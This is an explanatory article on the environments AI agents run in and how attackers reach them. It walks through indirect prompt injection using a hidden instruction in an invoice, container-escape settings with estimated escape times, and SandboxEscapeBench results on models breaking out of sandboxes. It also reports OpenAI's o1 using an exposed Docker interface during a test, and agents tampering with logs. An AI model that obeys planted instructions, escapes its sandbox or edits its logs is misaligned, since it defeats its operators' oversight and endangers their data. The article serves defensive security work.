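# Where AI Agents Run: Containers, Serverless Services, On-Premises Servers, Edge Devices and Hybrid Setups, and How Each Can Be Attacked

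## What an agent is made of and where each part can run

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, and an ordinary program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then chooses again. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows a definition from the programmer Simon Willison, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Companies use agents to write software and keep accounts, and private users let them manage e-mail and calendars. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent also runs commands, edits files and contacts other services, all of which has to happen on some machine.

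Where an agent runs largely determines what an attacker can reach after gaining influence over it. An agent may run in a container, which is a group of processes that has its own view of files and network but shares the kernel (the core of the operating system) of its host. It may also run in a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, or in a serverless service, where the provider starts and removes the machines and the customer supplies only code. Many agents run on an employee's laptop. Some run on-premises, meaning on servers that the organisation using the agent runs itself, and some run on edge devices such as phones, home hubs and robots. In a hybrid setup, a local part of the agent relies on a model in the cloud for some or all of its reasoning.

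### The five parts

An agent has five parts, and each can run on a different machine with a different owner, though the agent looks like one program to its user.

The **model** takes in text and returns text. It usually runs in its provider's datacentre, but it can also run on a company's own server. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a configurable model address, so the same program can work with a model in either place. Wherever it runs, the model cannot execute anything. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) notes that it can only propose a tool call, which is a request that something else run a command, read a file or contact a service.

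The **harness** is the ordinary program that builds the model's input, carries out its tool calls and keeps the history. It is also the natural place to set limits on the agent. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists maximum step counts, cost ceilings and points where a person has to approve an action.

The commands run in the **execution environment**. OpenAI's *Architecture*, a guide to its agent service, lists a remote sandbox, a laptop, a Docker container and an AWS Lambda function as possible environments. (A sandbox limits which files, networks and system functions a program can use.) The harness depends very little on which environment is used. In the design that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes, the harness sends a tool name and an input and receives a string of text, whether the environment is a container, a phone or a Pokémon emulator.

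**Credentials** are the passwords, keys and tokens that let the agent into other systems. Anthropic at first ran the harness, generated code and credentials together in one container. This gave the code ambient authority, meaning permissions it held because of where it ran. To steal the credentials, an attacker only had to get the model to read its environment. Anthropic has since moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach.

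The last part is the **network path**, which includes every route by which data can leave. It may be an open internet connection or a single gateway that allows requests only to approved addresses.

### One turn of the loop

Take an office agent that totals supplier invoices. The invoices arrive as files in a folder, and at the end of the month an employee asks the agent to add them up and post the sum to the accounting system. In the order that Bolin describes for Codex, the work goes like this:

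1. The harness combines the employee's request with its standing instructions, a description of each available tool and a note about the working folder. The result is the prompt.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call. Here it returns a call to extract the text of every file in the folder.
3. The harness passes the command to the execution environment, which runs it.
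4. The harness appends the output, in this case the text of all the invoices, to the prompt and sends the whole of it to the model again.
5. The model writes a short script that adds up the amounts. The script runs in the execution environment and the sum comes back the same way.
6. The model requests that the sum go to the accounting system. This call needs a credential and a network path.
7. The model returns a message to the employee instead of another tool call, and the loop stops.

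Bolin calls the whole stretch from request to reply a turn, and one turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. (The word is slippery: in OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* a turn is a single model step.)

The prompt grows until the harness has to condense it to fit the model's limit, and Codex sends the full conversation with every request. So whatever the agent reads travels to wherever the model runs. This qualifies some of the assurances made about split designs. In *New in Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic offers to run the loop itself while tools run on the customer's infrastructure, and promises that files and repositories do not leave the customer's perimeter. The files may stay there, but the text that a tool call extracts from them still has to reach the model for the agent to use it.

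### Prompt injection

Now suppose one invoice contains an extra line in tiny white type, an instruction to send the other invoices to an outside address. The employee does not see it, but the text extraction picks it up like any other line, and it reaches the model in the same stream as the employee's request. If the model follows the instruction, its next tool call is a command that sends the folder to that address.

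This is indirect prompt injection, in which the model reads text in outside material and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. The attacker never has to address the agent directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with the first systematic description of this kind of attack. The supplier behind the invoice can carry it out without an account, a password or a flaw in the software.

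Pirch and colleagues explain the weakness by comparison with ordinary computers. A processor can mark a region of memory as data and prevent it from being executed. Prompts have no equivalent way to separate data from instructions, and current models cannot reliably distinguish them. Prompts do carry labels that rank the system's and the user's messages by priority, but these labels only influence the model and don't enforce the ranking. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, calls the result "principal trust inversion", in which text from the outside world, the least trusted party, comes back through a tool and enters the model's planning as though it had authority.

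An injected instruction can also look harmless. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes 100 test tasks in which the user is honest and the attacker controls only a document. In one pattern, the document contains a "workflow handoff" note that the task is complete only after the reply is sent to a given recipient. The note reads like a routine office instruction and closely resembles the request in the invoice.

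*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which real attackers seldom do, so these are not rates to expect in an accounts office. But even a low success rate offers little protection if attackers can easily make many attempts. If attempts are independent, 200 of them at 0.5% each have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

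Newer models differ widely in how often they obey instructions planted in documents. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, put such instructions into documents that a user hands to the model, as in the invoice case, and counted how often the model issued the attacker's tool call. With seven fixed attack templates, the rate was 0% for GPT-5.5, 5.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 98.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fixed templates understate a model's vulnerability, however. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 17.9% to 98.2% once the attacks could adapt to it. A simple defence, converting the documents to images before the model read them, reduced that to 10.7%, because models are less inclined to obey text in a picture.

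OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* advises developers to design agents on the assumption that someone will attempt injection and data theft, and Pirch and colleagues treat the model as a completely untrusted component. If the model cannot be trusted, the limits have to come from the other four parts. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts it, "An agent that cannot send email cannot be hijacked into sending email." However, removing the e-mail tool does not achieve much if the agent can still run arbitrary commands on a machine with an open internet connection, because an attacker can try that channel instead.

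### Who controls which part

The table gives the usual arrangement for each environment. "Organisation" means the one that uses the agent.

| Environment | Model | Harness | Execution environment | Credentials | Network path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Model provider | Organisation | Organisation, or the cloud provider that runs the host | Organisation | Whoever runs the host |
| Virtual machine | Model provider | Organisation | Organisation inside the machine, often a cloud provider beneath it | Organisation | Organisation and cloud provider |
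| Serverless service | Model provider | Organisation, or the provider of a managed agent | Service provider | Organisation issues them, provider often stores them | Service provider, under the organisation's rules |
| Personal computer | Model provider | User | User | User | User or employer |
| On-premises server | Organisation | Organisation | Organisation | Organisation | Organisation |
| Edge device | Device maker | Device maker | Device maker and owner | Device maker and owner | Owner |
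| Hybrid setup | Split between the local side and a cloud provider | User or organisation | User or organisation | User or organisation | Local side, as far as the cloud provider's servers |

Exceptions are common, and the mixed cases deserve the most attention. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes one in which the harness runs on OpenAI's servers but controls what runs on the customer's machine. A small program on the customer's laptop or in its container opens an outbound connection and executes the commands that arrive over it.

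### Three sources of harm

The supplier with the doctored invoice belongs to the first group, outsiders who plant text in an e-mail, web page or add-on for the agent to read. Add-ons include "skills", which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that extend an agent. Pirch and colleagues report that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026 alone.

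An agent can also cause harm without an attacker, through its own mistaken or unwanted actions. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared the limit on how much text it could handle. An invoice agent with that habit would post a total that leaves out the last few suppliers. Another might delete invoices it takes for duplicates without being asked. A filter for malicious text wouldn't catch these errors because they involve no such text, but read-only access to the invoice folder would prevent the deletion whatever its cause.

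Some people also have access to the infrastructure, such as administrators, a cloud provider's staff or a thief with a stolen device. Such access was a problem for Anthropic as a provider. When its single-container agents got stuck, an engineer had to open a command line inside the container to find out why. The container often held user data, so in practice Anthropic could not debug the agents. Research on agents tends to exclude people with this kind of access. Pirch and colleagues assume an attacker with no direct access to the host, and Chu excludes the physical security of hardware. Those limits are reasonable for a study of cloud software, but less so for a study of a home hub, which any visitor can pick up.

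### Four questions for every environment

The hidden line in the invoice is the same wherever the agent runs, but its possible effects depend on the answers to four questions.

An injected instruction can make the agent read at least the invoices, since the agent needs them for its task. It may also reach more, because code that an agent generates can use the files, credentials and network available to its environment, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*. The environment made a measurable difference when Pirch and colleagues attacked four open-source agents. They harvested credentials only from OpenClaw, the one they tested without a sandbox.

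*Where can it send data?* The supplier gains nothing until the agent sends the invoices out. All four agents in the same tests sent unauthorised messages to outside parties, and only one, NemoClaw, blocked requests to arbitrary web addresses. NemoClaw could still leak data through its messaging account, so the answer has to cover every channel an agent can use.

Deleting an agent's sandbox removes the files inside it but does not recall an e-mail the agent has sent or reverse an entry it has made in the accounting system. The agent's memory, the notes it keeps between sessions, may also outlast the sandbox. Chu points out that an attacker can plant an instruction there in one session that takes effect in a much later one, so no single session contains evidence of both the planting and the effect.

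The employee probably wouldn't notice the attack, because they receive a correct total and a polite message. In 34 of the 41 scenarios in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply gave no sign of it. They also doubt that users will find the trace in the tool history, which is usually too long and complex to check by hand. Logs help if somebody reads them and the agent cannot alter them, but often it can. Pirch and colleagues managed to tamper with the log files of three of their four agents. Anthropic keeps its record of each session outside the sandbox, where an injected command cannot simply overwrite it.

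## Containers that share the host's kernel

Much open-source agent software runs tool calls in containers started with Docker, the best-known program for building and running containers. Developers choose Docker for speed and compatibility, according to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026). The main weakness of these containers is that they share the host's kernel.

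### How Linux builds a container

VMware describes a container as a combination of Linux kernel settings, which a program called a runtime puts in place. Docker's usual runtime is runC. The kernel has no built-in object for a container, and the processes inside one are ordinary host processes. An administrator on the host can see them in the same list as its other processes.

Namespaces determine what a process can see. SKA's *Containerisation Standards*, a guide for the software developers of a radio telescope, explains that a container's first process starts in separate namespaces for processes, networking and mounted file systems. If the office agent's script lists the running programs, it gets only those in its own container. If it opens a folder called "invoices", it finds whatever the operator has attached under that name, with no path from there to the rest of the host's disk.

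Control groups limit how much memory and processor time a container can use. This keeps a runaway script from taking resources that other containers on the host need, but it doesn't prevent data theft.

Linux also divides the powers of its administrator account, root, into separate capabilities. For example, one lets a process load new code into the kernel, and another lets a process take over a different one to debug it. A process can therefore be root inside a container and still lack the powers needed to damage the host. Docker withholds most capabilities unless the operator asks for them.

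A program can reach the disk or the network only through system calls to the kernel, and a filter called seccomp determines which calls the kernel allows from a given container. PrivSec.dev's *docker and oci hardening* also includes AppArmor and SELinux, which set further rules on what each program may access.

A container's files come from an image, which is a stack of read-only layers plus a setting that specifies which command to run first. The container writes its changes to a temporary layer on top, and deleting the container deletes that layer too.

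### Where a system call goes

When the agent's script opens an invoice, it makes a system call, and the processor switches to the host's kernel code, which has full control of the machine. The kernel checks the call against the filter, looks up the path in the container's namespace, checks whether the process may read the file and returns a reference to it. The same kernel also serves the host's own programs and every other container on the machine.

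The kernel that handles an attacker's requests also stores the records that confine the attacker. If the code behind a permitted system call has a flaw, a process in the container may be able to take control of the kernel, and the namespaces, capabilities and filters then no longer restrict it. A strict filter blocks access to some of the flawed code. This works well for a web server, because an operator can list the calls it needs in advance, but an agent that writes and runs arbitrary scripts needs a much wider range of calls.

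Microsoft points out in its *container security* guidance that a compromised kernel compromises every container that shares it. It does not consider the kernel a sufficient boundary between customers who may be hostile to one another. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues security weaknesses and defences, rates containers as generally weaker than virtual machines because a kernel usually exposes more to attack than a hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart.

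A kernel flaw from September 2026 allowed code in a container to become root on the host. In the code that handles connections between programs on the same machine, the kernel kept using a piece of memory after releasing it. The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) reported that working attack code was public while Ubuntu 26.04, a widely used version of Linux, still had no patch.

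### Settings that undo the isolation

An attacker doesn't need a kernel flaw to escape a container if the operator has switched off its protections. The table lists settings that turn them off, with Marchand and colleagues' estimates of how long a security professional who knows container escapes would need to escape.

| Setting | What code in the container gains | Time to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | Every capability, and access to the host's disks and other devices | Under 10 minutes |
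| Docker's control socket attached | The power to have the host start new containers with any settings | Under 10 minutes |
| Writable folder of host configuration files | The power to change files that the host acts on | Under 10 minutes |
| Host's process list shared, with the debugging capability | Access to the memory of the host's programs | About 10 minutes |
| The broad administration capability | The power to mount file systems and change control groups | 20 to 30 minutes |
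| The capability to load kernel modules | The power to run its own code in the kernel | About 30 minutes |

The control socket is the file through which programs send commands to Docker's background service, which normally runs as root. A coding agent can use it to build and test containerised software, so a developer may attach it without realising that it amounts to root access to the host. The risk from an attached folder depends on what it contains. The invoice agent needs a folder, and one that holds only invoices doesn't let it escape the container. The benchmark task behind the third row attaches the folder where Linux keeps its system configuration.

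At least one model has found an opening of this kind that its testers hadn't planned. Marchand and colleagues describe a case from OpenAI's 2024 documentation of its o1 model. During a hacking exercise, o1 scanned the network, found Docker's control interface exposed on the machine hosting the test, and used it to start containers and read protected files.

### SandboxEscapeBench

Marchand and colleagues, who work at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), wanted to know how often models can find and use such openings. Their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, appeared in March 2026, and they have since updated it with newer models. It has 18 tasks, each with one deliberately planted weakness:

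- Four tasks concern orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines. In one, the container holds a cluster account with too many rights.
- Eight concern the runtime and its settings. They include privileged mode, the control socket and two past flaws in runC.
- Six concern the kernel or its separation of processes, including Dirty COW, a well-known flaw from 2016.

An expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5. Two others rated the tasks independently, and no two ratings of the same task differed by more than two points.

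Testing escapes is risky, so each container ran inside a virtual machine, and a model that got out of the container was still inside that machine. The researchers put a short text file on the virtual machine's disk, outside the container, and a run succeeded only if the model submitted the file's contents. During development, models found four unintended routes through gaps in the virtual machine's setup. Two used the default password or a publicly known key of the software that managed the virtual machine, and two used a different kernel flaw from the planted one. The researchers closed all four.

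The model could run any command in the container, as root in most tasks. It could reach the host and the internet but had no search tool. It was told that it was in a container, that it should break out, and that this was authorised security work, but not what the weakness was. Each model had five trials per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per trial.

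GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both scored 40% at difficulty 3 and zero at difficulties 4 and 5. Seven tasks have difficulty 3 and five are harder, so to succeed in about half of all runs, both models must have succeeded in almost every attempt at the six easiest tasks, which include the first five settings in the table. The 40% figure is less certain because it comes from about 35 runs per model, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 56%.

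Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 18%, and GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights anyone can download, scored 16%. GPT-5.2's score of 27%, well below that of its predecessor GPT-5, is harder to interpret. Marchand and colleagues suggest that newer training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but in their transcripts it also gave up before using its budget in 92% of its failed runs and produced some kind of refusal in about 46% of all its runs, often asking for proof of authorisation. Its score therefore partly measures willingness, which might change if the request were worded differently.

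Many runs cost around $1, and success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. On the hard tasks, telling the models what the weakness was roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success, while GPT-5 gained little once it had more than about 100,000 tokens. Finding the flaw was a large part of the difficulty, at least for Opus 4.5, and an attacker who already knows which flaw a host has could describe it in the injected text.

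Within two months the benchmark was nearly saturated. The researchers tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per run, and Claude Mythos Preview, announced by Anthropic in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five tries. It failed in 14 of its 90 runs, and in all 14 its own attack had crashed the sandbox, so it could no longer issue commands. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed 30 to 32 times, with crashes in roughly half to two thirds of those failures.

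Some of this improvement comes from the budget, which was 40 times as large as in the original runs, so comparing the two sets of scores does not show how much the models themselves improved. The cause hardly matters to an operator, since an attacker can also pay for more tokens. The crashes matter more because they happen early and someone is likely to notice when a container or a whole host stops responding.

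### What the escape rates mean

The benchmark measures how often a model escapes when the container has a vulnerability, the model is told to look for one and nobody is watching, not how often agents escape from containers in use. Marchand and colleagues warn against reading the results as the likelihood of a full compromise in a defended system. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, UK AISI's summary of the original results, reports that every successful escape used a vulnerability that was already public. The benchmark therefore includes no escape from a patched, well-configured container.

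The security company Escape did test hardened containers, and reported the results in a sponsored article, Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026). Its agents escaped from misconfigured containers but never from hardened ones, whether these used runC or gVisor, a runtime that handles most system calls in a separate program before they reach the host's kernel. Escape has a commercial interest in the subject, and failed attempts don't rule out a later success. Still, the finding is consistent with the benchmark's, and both suggest that correct settings make a large difference.

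The vulnerabilities in the benchmark's tasks are old, but they still matter because operators leave known flaws unpatched for years. In June 2026, the Taiwanese news outlet iThome reported on its container escape page, *容器逃逸*, that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had warned that attackers were actively exploiting CVE-2022-0492. This kernel flaw had been public for four years, and one of the benchmark's difficulty-3 tasks uses it as the planted weakness.

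How far an operator can rely on a container depends on its settings and on whether the host is patched. A container with a setting from the top of the table offers almost no protection, because models of late 2025 already escaped from such containers nearly every time. On a host with an unpatched but publicly known flaw, the strongest models of spring 2026 could get out within a few attempts. No model in these tests escaped from a container with strict settings on an up-to-date host, but that protection lasts only until someone discovers the next kernel flaw, as happened in September.

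According to Marchand and colleagues' summary, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises that the separation a kernel enforces between standard containers is generally not a strong security boundary on its own. The centre recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove network access and other privileges that the program does not need. Marchand and colleagues tell agent developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. Docker's own product for running agents uses a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly, as the main boundary.

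### Agents on Kubernetes

Companies with many agents usually use Kubernetes to start their containers, place them on machines and remove them. Kubernetes manages a group of machines, called a cluster, and runs containers in pods. Each pod holds one or more containers on the same machine. All changes to the cluster go through a central service called the API server.

Kubernetes's ordinary tools fit agents badly, according to a post on the project's blog (Kubernetes, 2026). Those tools suit web services that run as many identical copies, none of which has to store data. An agent is a single workspace with its own files and may sit idle for hours between short bursts of work. An operator can imitate this by giving each agent its own one-copy service, network name and storage volume, but the post calls that an "operational nightmare" at scale.

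Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) announced Agent Sandbox as a formal part of the Kubernetes project. It adds an object called a Sandbox, a single pod that has a fixed name, keeps its storage across restarts, and can be paused and resumed. Starting a new pod takes about a second, which is noticeable when a person is waiting for the agent. To avoid this delay, the operator writes a template, and a "warm pool" keeps several sandboxes from that template running in advance. When a session begins, the harness submits a claim and immediately receives one of these sandboxes.

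Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* is an orchestrator that, according to its documentation, leaves isolation to runtimes such as gVisor or Kata Containers (which gives each pod a small virtual machine). The operator has to select such a runtime. The documentation's first example specifies an image but no runtime, so on a cluster with standard settings it would create an ordinary container that shares the host's kernel.

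An admission policy, a set of rules that the API server applies before it accepts a change, can prevent this. Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)*, an example from the project, rejects any Sandbox that doesn't use gVisor. It also forbids privileged mode, host folders (including the one with Docker's socket), shared process lists and added capabilities, which covers every setting in the earlier table. Another rule keeps the pod off the host's network, from which it could reach the cloud provider's metadata service, a local address that can provide temporary credentials.

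The policy checks every container in the pod, including those that run briefly to prepare the workspace. Otherwise, an attacker could run a preparatory container in privileged mode while the main one ran without it. But operators have to install the policy themselves, and as written it suits Google's managed version of Kubernetes.

### Limiting what an agent can change in the cluster

Some agents also administer the cluster they run on, reading logs, restarting failing services and changing how many copies of a program are running. An instruction injected into such an agent can do damage without a container escape, because the agent already has the necessary rights. One of the benchmark's tasks gives the container an account that is allowed to create new pods, and an expert needs about 10 minutes to use that account to gain access to the host.

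*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, October 2026) is a reference architecture for agents of this kind. It assumes that an attacker controls every tool call the agent makes, and examines what the infrastructure would still prevent. When the agent needs to run code it has written, it gets a new sandbox for that session from a warm pool. The sandbox uses gVisor or Kata, does not run as root, and has no Linux capabilities, cluster credentials or outside network access. Only a small scratch folder is writable. The image carries a cryptographic fingerprint so that nobody can replace its contents unnoticed.

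Podala Narasimha wants each sandbox to last for only one session, because a sandbox reused by different users can carry planted material from one to the next. This is hard to combine with Agent Sandbox's persistent storage, which lets an agent continue where it stopped. An agent that works on the same software project for weeks may need that continuity, but the invoice agent can start each month with an empty workspace and the new invoices.

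For changes to the cluster, the architecture uses two kinds of control. Role-based access rules determine which actions an account may take on which kinds of object, and in which section of the cluster. They are too coarse for some purposes, however. They can allow an agent to change the number of copies of a program, but they cannot allow every number except zero. An admission policy can, and the sample policy in the paper contains three rules:

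1. Agents may not change anything in the sections that hold the cluster's control software or the agents themselves.
2. Agents may not delete running programs. They have to propose the deletion for a person to review.
3. Agents may not reduce a program to zero copies.

The API server enforces these rules, so they still apply if an attacker steals the agent's credentials and contacts the server directly. However, the third rule still lets an agent cut a busy payment service from 50 copies to one, which could bring the service down. The sample policy also covers only accounts in the agents' own section of the cluster. In the full design, agents have no direct route to the API server and make changes through separate tool servers with their own accounts, so the operator has to extend the policy to those accounts.

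How much an agent may do alone depends on the risk. It can read freely and propose changes everywhere, but in production a person must approve any direct change, and the agent may not delete anything. A circuit breaker also limits agents that go wrong without an attacker. If an agent keeps restarting a service when the problem is in a database elsewhere, the breaker stops it after a set number of attempts and passes the problem to a person. Podala Narasimha considers such runaway loops the most likely harm in practice.

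The architecture is one independent researcher's design, and the paper reports no measured attack rates or costs. It evaluates the design only by reasoning through four imagined attacks, so the layers' combined protection remains untested. The architecture also depends on the cloud provider. According to Podala Narasimha, Google and Microsoft offer managed runtimes with stronger isolation on their Kubernetes services, while customers using Amazon's service have to install and patch such a runtime themselves.

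### The invoice agent in a container

The supplier's hidden instruction could do harm without escaping the container. In an ordinary Docker container, it could make the agent read every invoice in the attached folder and any key in the container's environment, then send them out, because Docker allows outbound connections unless the operator blocks them. The agent could also use the accounting key to post a false total and, if the folder is writable, alter or delete invoices. The employee would see a normal reply, and any log stored inside the container would be lost when the container was deleted. In a per-session sandbox with no keys and no outside network access, the agent could still read the invoices, but a direct attempt to send them would fail. An administrator would learn of the attempt only if the cluster records blocked connections somewhere the agent cannot reach.

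## Virtual machines and user-space kernels

In an ordinary container, the agent's system calls go straight to the host's kernel. gVisor, microVMs and full virtual machines all put a second kernel between the agent and the host's kernel. The largest companies that serve AI models typically use microVMs or gVisor, according to Marchand and colleagues. The designs differ in how much of the host's code an attacker can still reach, as tracing a single file read through each one shows.

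### gVisor

Google's gVisor is a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that does a kernel's work without a kernel's control over the machine. SoftwareSeni's *AI Agent Sandboxing Explained* describes how gVisor's central process, the Sentry, intercepts every system call from the sandbox and handles it itself.

When the agent's script opens an invoice, the call therefore goes to the Sentry. The Sentry looks up the path in its own records, checks whether the script may read the file, and fetches the contents from the attached folder, which a helper process has given it access to. This still requires some system calls to the host's kernel, but the Sentry can make only a limited set. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, counted 84 permitted calls, compared with 361 in Docker's standard filter.

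To reach the host, an attacker would first need a flaw in the Sentry. Google wrote the Sentry in Go, a language that prevents most of the memory errors that attackers use to take over kernels. Taking over the Sentry would give the attacker control of only a process with few rights, so they would also need a flaw in the host kernel's code for one of those 84 calls.

### MicroVMs

A virtual machine relies on the processor to isolate the guest (the system inside it) from the host. The guest has its own memory and kernel, and the processor returns control to the host whenever the guest does something the hypervisor must handle. On Linux, part of the hypervisor is KVM, a component of the host's kernel that uses the processor's virtualisation features. The rest is an ordinary host process that emulates the disk, the network card and other devices. The main difference between a microVM and a full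 virtual machine is that this process is smaller in a microVM.

Firecracker, which Amazon built for its serverless services, emulates very few devices. With Firecracker, the script's system call goes to the guest's own Linux kernel, which looks up the path and checks permissions just as the host's kernel does for a container. If the file is not in memory, the guest's kernel writes a virtual disk request to memory that Firecracker can read. Firecracker then reads the data from an image file on the host and copies it into the guest's memory. The host's kernel receives only a request for part of that large image file, without the invoice's name.

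A kernel flaw that would let an attacker escape a container gives an attacker in a microVM at most root access inside the guest. E2B, which sells Firecracker sandboxes for agents, gives the example of Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that lets a program alter the kernel's in-memory copies of files. On a host with ordinary containers, such a change reaches every other customer because they all share those copies, whereas each microVM has its own kernel and its own copies.

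To get further, the attacker needs a flaw in Firecracker's device code or in KVM. Even control of the Firecracker process doesn't give control of the host. antiTree's *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (2026) describes the next barrier, a program called the jailer. It starts as root, sets up namespaces, resource limits and a restricted folder, gives up its privileges and then replaces itself with Firecracker. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the resulting process can make only 55 system calls. The jailer has had flaws too. On 64-bit Arm processors, while still running as root, it followed links to other files without checking where they led. Amazon patched this in 2026.

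Kata Containers brings this design to Kubernetes. Each pod's containers run inside the pod's own virtual machine, so an attacker must escape the container before attacking the virtual machine. Kata uses a separate program for device emulation, which can be Firecracker, the similarly small Cloud Hypervisor or the much larger QEMU. The strength of the isolation therefore depends on which one the operator picks.

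### Full virtual machines

QEMU can emulate a whole personal computer, with firmware, a display, USB ports, sound and several generations of disk and network hardware. Combined with KVM, it is the usual way to run a full virtual machine on Linux. The file read takes the same route as in a microVM, from the guest's kernel to a virtual disk, then to a process on the host.

But the QEMU process contains far more code. The guest can send requests to every device the virtual machine has, whether or not the agent uses it, and an attacker needs a usable flaw in only one of them. Cloud providers and server tools usually confine the QEMU process further, but on a developer's computer it may run with all the rights of the person who started it.

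### What the guest and the host still share

A packet from the guest passes through the virtual network card into networking code on the host, which may be part of the host's kernel or a separate library. Operators don't always know which code handles their packets. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) admits not knowing what libslirp was, even though this library connected Dinaburg's own virtual machines to the network.

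Shared folders give an attacker another possible way to reach the host from the guest. A program on the host opens files on the guest's behalf and must ensure that no request leads outside the folder. Firecracker doesn't offer shared folders, so an operator would copy the invoices onto a virtual disk. This is less convenient, because the agent's changes don't appear in the original folder, but it removes a program that an attacker could target.

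Guests on a host also share a processor. One program's work leaves traces in the processor's caches and other internal stores, and another program can sometimes infer secrets from them. Kernel and processor updates reduce this risk but slow programs down somewhat. Andronchik and Lokhmakov exclude such attacks from their comparison because they consider an operator who runs untrusted code on its own machines, with no other customers on them. They note, however, that Weissman and colleagues have built working attacks on two versions of Firecracker. A provider that hosts many customers has to guard against such attacks, for example by never letting two customers use the same processor core at once.

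### Speed, memory and compatibility

SoftwareSeni reports that Firecracker starts in about 125 milliseconds and has a memory overhead of less than 5 MiB per microVM. Amazon gave the same figures when it introduced Firecracker in 2018, and they make it look somewhat faster and lighter than it is in practice. The start-up time is measured only until the guest starts its first program, not until an agent's tools are ready, and the overhead excludes the memory that the guest itself uses. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests from May 2026, E2B's default sandbox gave its guest about 480 MiB.

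gVisor has no operating system to boot, so it starts about as quickly as a container, and it takes memory from the host as programs need it. A full virtual machine starts firmware and a complete operating system, which usually takes several seconds or more. An operator can avoid much of the wait by restoring a saved state instead of starting afresh. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes a research system called DeltaBox that stores only the differences between an agent's successive states and can return to an earlier one in under 10 milliseconds.

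Once running, gVisor slows programs down in proportion to how often they call the kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran a Python command that loads two large data-analysis libraries 100 times in each sandbox. The gVisor runs produced 1.3 million system calls on the host, and Firecracker only about 17,000, because the guest's kernel handled the rest. They warn that these totals don't measure safety, and the totals don't measure speed either. But gVisor has to intercept each of the sandbox's calls, so a program that opens thousands of small files slows down much more than one that mostly calculates, such as a script that adds up invoices, which would hardly be affected. In a virtual machine, calculation runs at close to normal speed, and most of the delay comes from passing data through the virtual disk or network card.

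gVisor is also less compatible, since Google has to rewrite each Linux function that programs might want. Some are missing on purpose. In the same tests, gVisor refused io_uring, an interface for fast disk and network access with a long record of security flaws, and software that depends on it has to use a slower method or fail. A microVM contains a real Linux kernel and runs almost any Linux program. However, it needs a processor whose virtualisation functions are available, and many rented cloud machines are themselves virtual machines on which the provider has switched these functions off. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications and agent code, runs its microVMs on whole physical machines from Amazon, according to Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026).

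Most agents can do without a graphics processor in the execution environment, because the model runs elsewhere. An agent that trains small models or edits video may need one, and this favours the larger designs:

- QEMU can hand a physical card over to one virtual machine, and Kata can do the same when it uses QEMU. The guest gets nearly the card's full speed, but the host has to set aside all of the guest's memory in advance.
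- Amazon designed Firecracker without this feature.
- gVisor supports some Nvidia cards by passing requests on to the graphics driver in the host's kernel. This puts a large piece of host code back within the attacker's reach.

### The record of flaws

Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five products for running agent code, each built on a different engine, on the same server with default settings. The table shows how many different system calls each engine made on the host while loading the data-analysis libraries, how many its filter allowed, and how many flaws its developers had published in the two years to May 2026.

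| Engine | Design | Calls made | Calls allowed | Published flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Hypervisor | MicroVM | 8 | Filtered, number unknown | 2, one of which could allow an escape |
| Firecracker | MicroVM | 13 | 55 | 2, both able to affect the host |
| libkrun | MicroVM | 25 | No filter | 0 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 41 | 84 | 3, none of them an escape |
| runC | Container | 62 | No filter | 4, all escapes |

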